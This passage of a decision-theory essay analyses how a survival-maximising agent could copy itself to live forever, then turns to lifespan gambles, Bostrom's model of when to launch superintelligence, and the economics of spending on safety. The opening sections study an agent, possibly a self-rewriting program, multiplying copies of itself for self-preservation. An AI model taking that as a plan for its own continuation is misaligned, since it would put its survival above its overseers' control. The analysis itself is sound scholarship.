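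The number of copies can grow much more slowly than this. Sandberg and Armstrong show that it's enough for N to grow as logₐ(t), the logarithm of time to base a, provided that a is greater than 1 and less than 1/µ. The hazard rate in period t is then

µ^(logₐ t) = t^(logₐ µ).

When a is less than 1/µ, the exponent logₐ µ is below −1. So the hazard rate falls faster than 1/t, and fast enough for the sum to be finite.

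With µ at 10%, the base must be less than 10. Suppose the agent keeps two copies for the first 10 periods, four until period 100, and adds two more each time its age grows tenfold. This corresponds to a base of about 3.16. The agent will have only 12 copies at period one million and 18 at period one billion, but its chance of living forever is about 89.5%. That is slightly higher than under the scheme that started with one copy and added another every period, which would need a million copies by period one million.

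Adding one copy instead of two at each tenfold increase in age would not give the agent a real chance of living forever, because it would have only roughly a 40% chance of getting through each of infinitely many stages. But no working schedule is the slowest possible, because the agent could always delay the next copy by one period and still have some chance of living forever, though a slightly smaller one.

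The agent must also replace the copies it loses. The formula that Sandberg and Armstrong give for the rate of copying seems to contain a slip, with µ where 1 − µ belongs. If a fraction µ of the copies perish in each period, a fraction 1 − µ survive, so to go from logₐ(n) copies to logₐ(n + 1), each survivor must on average become

logₐ(n + 1) / ((1 − µ) × logₐ(n))

copies, counting itself. As n grows, this approaches 1/(1 − µ), which is 1.11 when µ is 10%, or one new copy for every nine survivors. The published formula would give 10. Their conclusion that the rate of copying stays bounded is correct either way.

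If each copy also becomes safer over time, a fixed number of copies may be enough. An agent with hazard rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on will certainly die if it is alone. But if it keeps two independent copies with those hazard rates, the chances of losing both are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which gives it a 50% chance of living forever.

### Risks that destroy every copy

The copying scheme depends heavily on the copies' fates being independent. If there is also a constant chance c of losing all of them at once in each period, the chance of lasting n periods can't exceed (1 − c)ⁿ, so the agent will certainly die eventually. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet hitting the planet. Sandberg and Armstrong use the term "common-mode risks" for dangers that affect every copy identically, and expect them to matter more in practice than the chance of many copies dying separately by bad luck.

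Copies that share only some of their risks are much less of a problem. Suppose half of the agent's copies are in one building and always perish together, while the rest are independent. Together, the copies in the building protect the agent only as well as a single copy would. With 22 copies, the agent is as safe as it would be with 12 independent ones, so it can still live forever if it adds copies about twice as fast. This would no longer hold if having more copies created new dangers, for example by making them a more tempting target for terrorists.

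Engineers face similar limits when they add backup parts. Jones, in *Common Cause Failures and Ultra Reliability*, distinguishes between failures that come from a single external event and failures in which several systems go wrong in the same way for the same reason. A power surge might destroy every running computer but spare one in a cupboard, whereas a design defect could ruin that one too, perhaps months later. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, warns that common causes can be a major source of failure in highly redundant systems, and cites Three Mile Island as an accident involving them. Anderson, Stott and colleagues, in *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*, point to increased complexity as another consideration for designers of crewed rockets.

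Models of animal populations show how much shared risks can matter. *Stochastic models of population extinction* (Ovaskainen and Meerson, 2010) reviews models in which the environment can support only a limited number of animals. Even in a stable environment, such a population eventually dies out with probability one, but the average time this takes grows exponentially with the population's size. When strong, rapid changes in the environment affect all the animals together, the average time may grow only as a power of the population's size, so that each doubling of the population multiplies the time by the same factor, such as four. *Population extinction in a fluctuating environment* (2008) found that when the changes are both strong and long-lasting, a larger population doesn't last any longer. Biologists have seldom observed enough extinctions to test these mathematical results directly.

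Some shared risks come from the copying system itself, which might fail to detect that a copy has perished or replace it with a faulty one. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest having several independent systems to manage the copies, with further systems to repair the managing systems, and letting the whole structure grow slowly. They accept that outside dangers, and perhaps design flaws, will still limit how well this works.

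An agent that can rewrite its own program might remove whatever makes it protect itself, and identical copies could all share this flaw. Eubanks points out that, by a theorem of Alan Turing's, no procedure can determine for every such program whether it will eventually destroy itself. He also argues that every agent of this kind has an unknown extra chance of destroying itself, which he derives from an average over all possible programs. That doesn't follow, because an agent's program needn't be random, and it might be possible to prove that a particular program is safe.

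Physics may rule out living forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the agent can spread only through a growing sphere, and Sandberg and Armstrong calculate that the number of copies can grow no faster than the cube of time. That limit still allows far more copies than the agent needs. The accelerating expansion of the universe is a more serious obstacle, because the agent will eventually run out of material it can reach and have to stop adding copies. Matter that can store information may also be unstable in the very long run, in which case every copy would perish.

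The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979 that a finite amount of energy could support infinitely many years of conscious experience if periods of activity alternated with longer and longer hibernation. Ord notes that the conscious years would become so sparse that their total value might be a much smaller infinity than that of flourishing all the time. Hibernation also wouldn't remove shared risks, since a comet could hit a sleeping agent.

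An agent that is unsure whether physics allows endless copying can still estimate that it has a real chance of surviving forever. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that endless copying is possible, and that copying would then give it an 89% chance of living forever, its overall chance is 0.89%. But if living forever is all it wants, it should plan only for the case where endless copying is possible. Otherwise it would die eventually, and it wouldn't care whether that happened tomorrow or in a trillion years.

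### What another copy adds

Most agents would care about that difference, so we now consider an agent that wants to survive for a long but finite time. If µ is 10%, each additional copy removes 90% of the remaining risk in a period, so it raises the chance of surviving that period by only a tenth as much as the previous copy did.

Over a longer horizon, the gains can rise before they fall. For an agent that wants to last 1,000 periods, the second copy adds almost nothing, the third adds 37 percentage points and the fourth adds 54. The gains then shrink quickly, to 8.5 points for the fifth copy, 0.9 for the sixth and 0.09 for the seventh.

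An agent with other aims will soon stop adding copies. Suppose it considers a copy worth the upkeep only if that copy adds at least one percentage point to the chance of lasting 1,000 periods. It will then keep five copies. If each copy needs only a tenth of the upkeep, so that the agent requires only a tenth of a point, it will keep six.

A survival maximiser will keep trying to raise its chance of survival, but making more copies may not be the best use of its effort. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance in each period of losing every copy at once. Once the agent has seven copies, an eighth would add about 0.009 percentage points to its chance of lasting 1,000 periods, while halving the shared risk would add about 0.05. It would do better to reduce the shared risk, for example by watching for comets or moving some copies to another planet. Halving that risk again would add about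 half as much, but a survival maximiser would still want to do it.

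## How much of its chance of survival should an agent risk for a longer life?

A patient may reasonably accept a 5% risk of dying in surgery if success would give her many more years. If every extra year is worth as much to her as the one before, a long enough life can make up for any risk of death short of certainty, and she may keep gambling until she is almost sure to die. If her utility has a ceiling, she will stop gambling at some point and protect her chance of survival, but she must then turn down a vastly longer life to avoid a tiny extra risk.

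### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, turned this conflict into a puzzle about a series of trades. Suppose a woman has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years (a 1 followed by ten billion zeros) and will otherwise die within an hour. For a penny, a stranger offers to lengthen that possible life to a number of years written as a 1 followed by 10^(10^10) zeros, but her chance of survival will fall by a millionth of itself, from 80% to 79.99992%.

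If she accepts, the stranger makes the same kind of offer again, this time for free. With each trade, her possible lifespan becomes ten to the power of the previous one, and she loses another millionth of her remaining chance of getting it. After about 2.3 billion trades, she has a 1 in 10^1000 chance of an unimaginably long life and will otherwise be dead within the hour. The stranger then offers to give back her original gamble for another penny. She would presumably pay, and would then have the gamble she started with and two cents less.

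Yudkowsky built the puzzle on an argument by the computer engineer Wei Dai, who had considered only a single trade. Dai pointed out that if utility over lifespans is unbounded, any chance of survival, however small, is better than an 80% chance of the original lifespan as long as the life it offers is long enough. He took this as a reason to reject unbounded utility. Many people would readily refuse Dai's single trade. Yudkowsky's series of small trades is harder to refuse, because someone who likes every trade but prefers the starting point to the final result has circular preferences. He admitted that the puzzle confused him.

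Diminishing returns on lifespan don't solve the dilemma. Even if the woman's utility is the logarithm of her lifespan, the first trade raises her utility from ten billion to 10^(10^10). LessWrong's *Lifespan Dilemma*, a short reference entry on the puzzle, concludes that refusing the final gamble seems to require either a bounded utility function or giving up expected utility maximization.

An agent with unbounded utility could still stop somewhere on this path if its utility grew slowly enough. The first lifespan is a tower of three tens, 10^(10^10), and each trade adds one more ten. Suppose the agent's utility is the number of tens. Giving up a millionth of its chance of survival for another ten raises its expected utility until the tower has about a million tens, so the agent stops there with a 29% chance of survival. But it would accept every trade in Yudkowsky's second series, where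 the number of tens in the new tower equals the previous lifespan in years and each trade removes only one part in ten billion of the chance.

### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses smaller numbers. A dying man has a ticket that will give him one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket that gives him ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives him a hundred years with probability 0.999². After n trades, he has a ticket for 10ⁿ years that works with probability 0.999ⁿ. After 50,000 trades, his ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

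If a survival maximiser has a fixed horizon of 50 years, it should take ticket two, which lasts long enough and has a 99.8% chance of working. Every later ticket gives it a lower chance of being alive at that date. An agent that cares about the length of its life has to decide how much those later tickets are worth.

Suppose first that the agent's utility is the number of years it lives. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of survival by 0.999, so it multiplies expected utility by 9.99. The agent therefore accepts every trade, even though its chance of survival falls below a half at ticket 693 and below 1 in 1,000 at ticket 6,905. If the devil never runs out of tickets, the agent's chance of survival approaches zero.

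Now suppose the utility of living t years is t/(t + 100). A hundred years is worth 0.5, a thousand about 0.91, and every finite life is worth less than 1.

| Ticket | Years | Chance | Expected years | Expected utility with t/(t + 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.99 | 0.0908 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 99.8 | 0.4990 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 99.7% | 997 | 0.9064 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 9,960 | 0.9861 |
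| 5 | 100,000 | 99.5% | 99,501 | 0.9940 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 99.4% | 994,015 | 0.9939 |

This agent stops at ticket five, with a 99.5% chance of living for 100,000 years. It would also refuse to move to a 99.4% chance of living for a trillion years, or any other finite number. It would still accept more years if they carried no risk, so it isn't satiated. But it has so little utility left to gain that no number of extra years can make up for lowering its chance by another 0.1 percentage points.

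An agent can be this careful even if it wants a very long life. If its utility from living t years is t/(t + 1,000,000), it needs a million years to get halfway to the upper limit, and it stops at ticket nine. It then has a 99.1% chance of living for a billion years.

An agent whose utility is the square root of its years never stops trading, because each trade multiplies its expected utility by about 3.16. An agent with logarithmic utility stops at about ticket 1,000, with a 37% chance of survival, but only because the devil multiplies the years by ten each time. If he squared the years instead, each trade would double the logarithm and the agent would never stop. A ceiling on utility therefore protects the agent against any series of offers, while diminishing returns without a ceiling protect it only against some.

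### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that the problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers or on expected utility. Every way of ranking gambles like these has at least one of three features.

- It is reckless if, for any sure payoff and any chance above zero, there is a finite payoff that would be better to have at that chance. However good a life the agent is certain to have, it should give it up for a one-in-a-trillion chance of some longer one.
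- It is timid if a slight drop in the probability of a payoff sometimes can't be outweighed by any finite increase in its size. This must remain true however strictly we define "slight".
- It is non-transitive if A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Suppose an agent starts with a hundred years of life for certain, and its ranking of gambles isn't timid. Then, on some definition of a slight drop in the chance of survival, there is always a longer life that makes the drop worthwhile. If reducing the current chance by 0.1% always counts as slight, 13,809 such trades bring it below one in a million. Each gamble is better than the one before, so if the ranking is transitive, the last is better than the hundred certain years. The same method works for any chance above zero, so the ranking is reckless.

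Someone might object that the reductions could keep shrinking, so that the chance approached, say, 50% but never fell below it. Beckstead and Thomas answer that once the chance is close enough to 50%, one slight drop brings it to 50% and another takes it below. A ranking that ruled out either drop would have to be timid near 50%.

Whether an agent that maximises expected utility is reckless or timid depends only on whether its utility is bounded above. Suppose it can keep a guaranteed life with utility u or take a chance p of a longer one. If utility is unbounded, some life has utility greater than u/p, and a chance p of that life is better than the guaranteed one. If utility is bounded, there may be no such life. For example, if a life of t years has utility t/(t + 100), a guaranteed hundred years is better than a 50% chance of any finite life, and a guaranteed four thousandths of a second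 is better than a one-in-a-trillion chance of any finite life.

A stronger dislike of risk doesn't necessarily help either. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, agents can give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble by transforming probabilities, for instance by squaring them. Beckstead and Thomas point out that this doesn't prevent recklessness if utility is unbounded. If probabilities are squared and utility equals years of life, each of the devil's trades still multiplies the ticket's value by 9.98.

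An agent that gave up transitivity could prefer each ticket to the last and still prefer the first to the 50,000th. Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave that option aside. Such preferences violate the order axiom and expose the agent to the same kind of trick as the woman who paid two cents and ended up with what she already had. The agent could avoid the trick by looking ahead and refusing to start, but it would still need some way to decide which ticket to keep.

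### What a ceiling on utility costs

A ceiling on utility seems the best of these options for one person's lifespan, but it leads to some strange choices. Suppose an agent whose utility from living t years is t/(t + 100) has a 10% chance of living for 10,000 years and will otherwise die now. It would refuse to exchange this for a 9.9% chance of a finite life of any length. That may seem reasonable, since 10,000 years is already a lot to lose.

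Beckstead and Thomas's argument about saving lives also applies to years of life, and it makes this refusal look worse. We can split the agent's 10% chance of 10,000 years into a 9.9% part and a 0.1% part. If we then multiply the years in the larger part by ten and take one year from the smaller part, the agent has a 9.9% chance of 100,000 years and a 0.1% chance of 9,999, which looks much better. After 10,000 such changes, it has a 9.9% chance of an enormously long life and no years left in the smaller part. If every change were an improvement, the agent should have accepted the exchange it refused.

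So the agent has to reject one of the changes, and with this utility function it rejects the seventh. That change would turn a 9.9% chance of ten billion years into a 9.9% chance of a hundred billion. It would also reduce 9,994 years to 9,993 in the smaller part, which is 99 times less likely. The agent thinks the lost year matters more. Few people who value extra years of happy life at all would agree.

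A second problem concerns things the agent can't change. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that the total value of good lives in the universe has a ceiling. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would then have only trivial value if enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies. The years a person has already lived raise a similar problem. If a woman has lived for 100,000 years and applies t/(t + 100) to her whole life, she should accept the devil's tickets up to number eight instead of stopping at number five. Her past years have put her on a flatter part of the curve, where losing a few more years matters less to her compared with gaining very many.

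She could count only her future years, but then she may later reject her earlier plans. Suppose she knows that in 1,000 years she'll have to choose between a certain 100 more years and a gamble with equal chances of 1,000 more years and immediate death. Today she prefers the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.931, against 0.917 for the certain 100 years. When the time comes, the first 1,000 years will no longer count, so the certain 100 years will have a utility of 0.50 and the gamble 0.45, and she'll refuse the gamble.

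A ceiling is also harder to defend for bad years than for good ones. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra happy years have bounded value, though they mention Bernard Williams's argument for a limit, which is that a very long life would become boring. They doubt even more that further years of misery become less bad. If the badness of t years of suffering were t/(t + 100), for example, a person should prefer a 50% chance of a trillion years of suffering to a 51% chance of 10,000 years.

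An agent could limit how good extra good years can be in total, but not how bad extra bad years can be. It would then refuse the devil's later tickets, but it would also accept many certain years of suffering to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently more, which seems extreme too. Still, these problems arise with lifespans nobody can have at present, whereas an agent with no limit on the value of good years may accept near-certain death tonight. For an agent that cares about its own survival, I expect most people to find the limit easier to accept.

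### Ignoring tiny chances, or simply stopping

Another way to resist the devil is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. Beckstead and Thomas object that the rule depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years could be described as one likely outcome or as a huge number of slightly different decades, each too improbable to consider. Under the second description, the rule would make the offer worthless.

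They propose a better version, called tail discounting, which sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes of each option, up to some small total probability, and uses them only to break ties. Its recommendations no longer depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. But if the limit is one in a million, it implies that an agent should accept any smaller risk of death for a penny, even if it would otherwise live for a trillion years.

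Both versions also do little to keep the agent alive. Suppose it values all years equally and ignores chances below one in a million. It will accept 13,808 of the devil's tickets before stopping, because each still has more than a one-in-a-million chance of working. To keep a 50% chance of survival, it would have to ignore every probability below 50%, which would make it useless at most ordinary decisions.

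One reader of *The Lifespan Dilemma* suggested refusing at an arbitrary step, because human motives don't fit together well enough to give a principled answer. This would save the agent's life if it stopped early. It resembles the earlier puzzle about naming a number, where any large enough answer seemed acceptable. But an agent that values all years equally can't use that reasoning here, because it ranks later tickets higher. If it stops after a million tickets, its chance of survival is less than 1 in 10^434. To stop early, it must care about something other than expected years, and a bounded utility function is one way to describe what else it might care about.

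### Putting endless life first

Someone who thinks that only an endless life is worth great risks still needs a way to choose between the devil's tickets. She could rank living forever above every finite life, just as an agent that gives survival lexical priority ranks survival above comfort. But the tickets offer only finite lives, so her chance of living forever is zero with each of them, and this ranking doesn't help her choose.

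If a real chance of endless life is available, her ranking makes her more reckless than before. By that ranking, she should give up a certain trillion years for a 1 in 10^1000 chance of living forever. Beckstead and Thomas argue that all reckless theories lead to this result. If a tiny chance of some finite life is better than a certain trillion years, and living forever is better than that finite life, then the same tiny chance of living forever must be better still.

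She could instead give endless life a higher but limited utility, such as 2, while keeping t/(t + 100) for finite lives. She would then exchange a guaranteed million years for a chance of living forever only if that chance were at least about 50%. This seems much more sensible, but it is another bounded utility function. Among finite lives, she still stops at ticket five, with all the problems that causes.

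### Doing without a formal theory

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel recommends rejecting formal theories in cases like these. He regards decision theory as a model that is useful for some choices but fails when values are huge or probabilities are tiny. He notes that physicists don't apply quantum mechanics and general relativity to every problem either, and that people made rational decisions long before anyone had a formal theory. He declines to say exactly where the theory stops working because he thinks the boundary is vague.

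The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that any complete theory, formal or not, will be reckless, timid or non-transitive. He thinks giving up the formulas only avoids the question of what to do. Beckstead and Thomas's proof supports a stronger reply, because it doesn't require a complete ranking. By their definition, a theory is timid if it doesn't rank the safer ticket below the riskier one. Someone who refuses to rank the two is therefore also timid, though more mildly, since she needn't claim that the safer ticket is better.

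Schwitzgebel answered that he could reasonably refuse to commit himself in advance. If he ever met the devil, there might be a best choice, but he can't know now what it would be. He isn't sure that a person who lived for 10^500 years would still be him in the sense that matters. He does think he should take the ticket for ten years and refuse the one for 10^500, although the second would have a 61% chance of working. His view explains why a person may lack an answer to the strangest cases, but it doesn't help with large gains at ordinary probabilities, where the same conflict can arise.

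### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers a gamble of this more ordinary size. He asks when launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) would benefit people alive today, if it might kill everyone or greatly extend their lives. He compares the decision to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's hazard rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. By the 1/h rule, that gives an expected lifespan of around 1,400 years. If the launch carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises expected lifespan whenever

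(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom stresses that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

The limit is much lower if people give later years less weight. His formulas give these limits for a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counting equally | 97% |
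| 60 years instead of 1,400, all counting equally | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life after the launch twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing returns as well | 61% |

Discounting makes such a difference because it caps utility. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the cap is about 33 discounted years, and an agent would stop at the devil's third ticket.

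To model diminishing returns, Bostrom mainly uses a power function in which the utility of t years is proportional to t^0.74, an exponent based on estimates from health economics. Without discounting, this function would reduce the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. The function has no ceiling, so an agent that used it without discounting would accept all the devil's tickets. The agent would also accept any risk of death up to 40% to double its remaining life, however long that was. If someone offered it ten such doublings in a row at a 39% risk each, it would accept them all and have a 0.7% chance of surviving.

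Bostrom thinks that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die, even with $10,000 added. The coin toss is also a bad bet under the power function, but many gambles that seem almost as bad would be worth taking. With t/(t + 100), the acceptable risk in his example would be 69%, if we treat 40 and 1,400 years as fixed lifespans. A person who refuses even a 10% risk must think that 40 more years are worth at least 90% as much as 1,400, unless she cares about something besides the length of her life.

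### Waiting for the odds to improve

An agent can sometimes postpone a gamble. In Bostrom's later models, people can delay the launch of superintelligence while researchers make it safer, but some will die in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of 9.4 years if all years count equally. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%, and further safety gains no longer outweigh the 2.5% annual hazard rate people face while waiting.

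Discounting at 3% lengthens the delay to 11.3 years, because the distant years that a successful launch would add count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, people should wait only 6.7 years. Adding diminishing returns raises this to 8.4 years. These assumptions have a modest effect on the delay compared with their effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. When the danger is shrinking quickly, both cautious and less cautious agents have good reason to wait for a while, but not much reason to wait for decades.

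Faster progress in reducing the risk can either lengthen or shorten the best delay. Suppose the starting risk is 80% and all years count equally. If the risk will never fall, people should launch at once, since waiting gains them nothing. If it falls by 10% a year, they should wait 13.8 years. If it falls by 90% a year, they should wait only 1.9 years, because the launch soon becomes safe enough.

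Bostrom also considers the view that a life is full at about 70 years, like a cup that can hold no more, and that later years add little. On this view, much longer delays would be best, since young people could lose most of a full life and would gain little from living for centuries. He rejects the view because he suspects its holders are thinking of the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He sees no reason for years after the seventieth to lose their value if medicine could restore youth and health. That is a good reply to people whose reasons are illness or loneliness, but it doesn't show that a healthy person must want 1,400 years.

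### When everyone takes the same risk

A failed launch in Bostrom's model would kill everyone, unlike a failed operation, which kills only the patient. His calculations include only people alive now, so they don't count the loss of all future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticises this restriction in *Full speed ahead!* and points out that it is unusual for Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Bostrom acknowledges the omission. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he doesn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth, but that it's still worth working out what follows from it.

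Critics in that discussion replied that existing people care about the future too. Jan Kulveit's examples were wanting one's children to have happy lives and wanting the world not to end. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences, and notes that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. But this reply covers only relatives who are already alive. A person who wants humanity to continue after her death would lose that in a failed launch but not by dying in surgery, and a count of her own remaining years leaves out this loss.

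The model also treats death as the worst that can happen. Another commenter argued that a launch could instead leave large numbers of people in permanent servitude. Suppose failure led to a life that was as bad as the 1,400 years would be good. If all years count equally, the launch would then be worth it only if the risk of failure were below about 49%, because

(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 1,400 > 40.

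If suffering could last much longer than 1,400 years, the acceptable risk would be lower still.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk. He cites no survey for the 1% figure. But Bostrom's own analysis implies that people should disagree about the gamble, since the old or seriously ill have less to lose by an early launch than the young and healthy. Each patient can decide whether to have risky surgery, but whoever decides to launch an AI that might kill everyone imposes that risk on people who would have refused it.

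## When is more safety no longer worth its price?

Safety usually costs money. A safer car or an extra medical scan raises a person's survival probability but leaves her less to spend on other things. Economists often describe this choice with a simple form of expected utility. Let p be the agent's survival probability over some period, c its consumption (what it spends on things other than safety) and u(c) the utility of being alive with that much to consume. If death has a utility of 0, and money left behind is worth nothing to the agent, its expected utility is

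p × u(c).

A survival maximiser is the special case in which u(c) does not depend on consumption. An agent that also values consumption will at some point stop giving it up for more safety, and the formula gives that point.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose an agent can raise its survival probability by a tiny amount Δp if it gives up a tiny amount of consumption Δc. The extra chance of living is worth u(c) × Δp. The lost consumption costs p × u′(c) × Δc, where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. That cost is multiplied by p because the agent will miss the consumption only if it lives. The trade breaks even when the two are equal, so the most the agent will pay per unit of survival probability is

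Δc / Δp = u(c) / (p × u′(c)).

Economists call this rate the value of a statistical life. The name comes from adding up many small payments. Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, give the example of a measure that cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 and costs $2,000 per person. If 1,000 people pay for it, they spend $2 million and prevent one death on average. Someone who would pay the $2,000 might still refuse to die for $2 million, since the rate applies only to small changes in risk.

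If utility is the square root of consumption, u(c)/u′(c) is 2c. An agent with 100 units to consume and a 90% chance of survival would give up about 2.2 units for one more percentage point of survival, since the rate is 200/0.9, or about 222 units per unit of probability.

### When to stop buying

Suppose this agent has 100 units and faces a 10% risk of death. Each unit it spends on safety halves the remaining risk, and its utility is the square root of the number of units it has left.

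| Units spent on safety | Risk of death left | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.000 |
| 1 | 5% | 9.452 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 9.652 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 9.726 |
| 4 | 0.625% | 9.737 |
| 5 | 0.3125% | 9.716 |

The agent does best, in whole units, by spending four. A fifth would add about 0.03 to expected utility by making the agent safer but take away about 0.05 by leaving it less to consume. The agent would still accept another halving of its risk for free, so it isn't satiated. It stops at four because each halving removes half as much risk as the one before but uses just as many units. If each halving took only a tenth of a unit, the same agent would choose seven of them and face a risk of about 0.08%.

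An agent with the same preferences but 10,000 units would spend ten of them on safety and cut its risk to about 0.01%. It buys more safety than the poorer agent because it has a better life to lose and would hardly notice a missing unit. But it spends only 0.1% of its resources on safety, whereas the poorer agent spends 4%.

Getting richer can raise or lower the share spent on safety, depending on how quickly extra consumption loses its value and how quickly extra spending on safety loses its effect. In this example, spending on safety loses its effect very quickly, since ten units remove almost all of the risk.

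### Satiated with things, hungry for years

Hall and Jones argue that in a country like the United States, the share of income spent on health should rise as people get richer. In the simplest version of their model, a person has a constant hazard rate, so her expected lifespan x is one divided by that rate. She splits her income between consumption c and health spending m, which lengthens her life. If every year counts equally, her lifetime utility is x × u(c).

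Moving one unit of income from consumption to health adds x′(m) × u(c) to her lifetime utility, where x′(m) is the lifespan that one more unit of health spending buys, and takes away x × u′(c). At the best split these are equal, which can be rearranged as

m / c = (m × x′(m) / x) ÷ (c × u′(c) / u(c)).

The first bracket is the percentage by which her lifespan rises when health spending rises by 1%. The second is the percentage by which her utility rises when consumption rises by 1%. If the second falls faster than the first as she gets richer, she should spend a growing share of her income on health.

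Suppose a 1% rise in health spending always lengthens life by 0.1%. With square-root utility, a 1% rise in consumption always raises utility by 0.5%, so a person should spend one-sixth of their income on health whether they are rich or poor.

Hall and Jones think the value of extra consumption falls faster than this. Their main case is u(c) = b − 1/c, where b is a constant that utility approaches but never reaches. If b is 1, going from two units of consumption to four raises utility from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from four to eight raises it only to 0.875. Someone with an income of 2.2 units should then spend 9% of it on health, and someone with 5.2 units should spend 23%.

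The richer person is closer to having all the consumption she can enjoy in a year. A third car or another television would add little to her life, while living another year would give her another full year of utility, u(c). So the closer she is to satiation in consumption, the more of it she will give up to live longer.

The constant b matters because these utilities are measured relative to death. Adding the same number to the utility of every level of consumption therefore makes each year of life more valuable compared with what a person could buy in it, though in most of economics it would change nothing.

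Diminishing returns on lifespan needn't change the result. Hall and Jones point out that if lifetime utility were u(c) times lifespan raised to a small power, the health share would still rise, because a 1% longer life would always add the same percentage to utility. But the share could stop rising and start to fall if the value of lifespan had a ceiling. For example, if a person's utility from x expected years is proportional to x/(x + 100), a 1% longer life adds about 0.56% to her utility when she expects 80 years, but only 0.09% when she expects 1,000. The share would also stop rising if doctors could already keep people alive to an age beyond which no amount of money could help.

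### Thirty per cent by 2050?

To apply the model to the United States, Hall and Jones estimated how much health spending had reduced deaths at each age between 1950 and 2000. They couldn't observe this directly, so they assumed that better medical technology and higher spending together caused two-thirds of the fall in deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide, and factors such as education and cleaner air caused the rest.

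They then compared the cost of preventing one more death with what people would pay to prevent it. For people in their early forties, the cost in 2000 was about $1.9 million, while published values of a statistical life ranged from roughly $2 million to $9 million. On these figures, the country was spending about the right amount on this age group or too little. Each extra year of life cost about $39,000 for people in their early fifties but about $379,000 for people in their early nineties.

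Hall and Jones projected that the best share to spend on health would exceed 30% by 2050 in most versions of their model, with results from 23% to 45%. Americans spent 5.2% in 1950 and 15.4% in 2000. Life expectancy would reach only about 81.5 years in 2050, up from 76.9 in 2000, because the returns on health spending diminish sharply.

The projection depends heavily on the inputs. If the value of extra consumption falls only about as fast as it does under logarithmic utility, the best share declines slowly instead of rising. If a statistical life is worth $5 million instead of the $3 million that Hall and Jones mainly use, the best share was already 28% in 2000, nearly double what the country spent.

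Actual spending has since risen slowly. Hardiman (2026), in *National health expenditures, 2024*, reports that health care was 18.0% of American GDP in 2024, similar to its share throughout the previous decade except for a jump to 19.7% in 2020, during the pandemic. The latest official projections are 18.7% for 2026 and 20.6% for 2034, according to *National Health Expenditures Continue to Rise*, a summary by the budget watchdog CRFB. To reach 30% by 2050, the share would have to grow by about 0.6 percentage points a year after 2034, more than twice the rate projected for 2024 to 2034.

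The gap is smaller than it looks because Hall and Jones exclude investment from total spending, so 30% on their measure is a smaller percentage of GDP. They were also calculating what would be best for people, not predicting what governments and insurers would do, so a flat share could mean that Americans are spending too little on health. Still, Hall and Jones support their model by noting that health spending tends to grow faster than income across countries, so a decade in which the American share barely changed should count somewhat against it.

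Evidence about individuals is also mixed. Hall and Jones cite studies in which the value of a statistical life grew about twice as fast as income, as their main case implies. But they acknowledge that health spending within the United States rises much less than proportionally with a person's income. They suspect that insurance hides the effect, since it limits how much people can choose to spend on their own care.

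### When growth itself is dangerous

New technologies can save lives, as vaccines do, or endanger them, for example through nuclear accidents. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) asks how fast an economy should grow when both kinds are possible. He finds that under standard assumptions about preferences, the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so people come to prefer safety to further growth. The best rate of consumption growth may then be far below what is feasible, and in some cases it is zero.

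In a simplified example, a new technology would double a person's consumption for the rest of her life but might kill her at once. If her utility from consumption c is u(c) = 1 − 1/c, the highest risk of death she should accept falls quickly as she gets richer.

| Consumption before doubling | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|
| 2 units | 33% |
| 20 units | 2.6% |
| 200 units | 0.25% |

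With square-root utility, she should accept any risk below 29% no matter how rich she is, so the result depends on consumption losing its value quickly. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, an online guide to his work, describes safety as "a luxury good", meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer.

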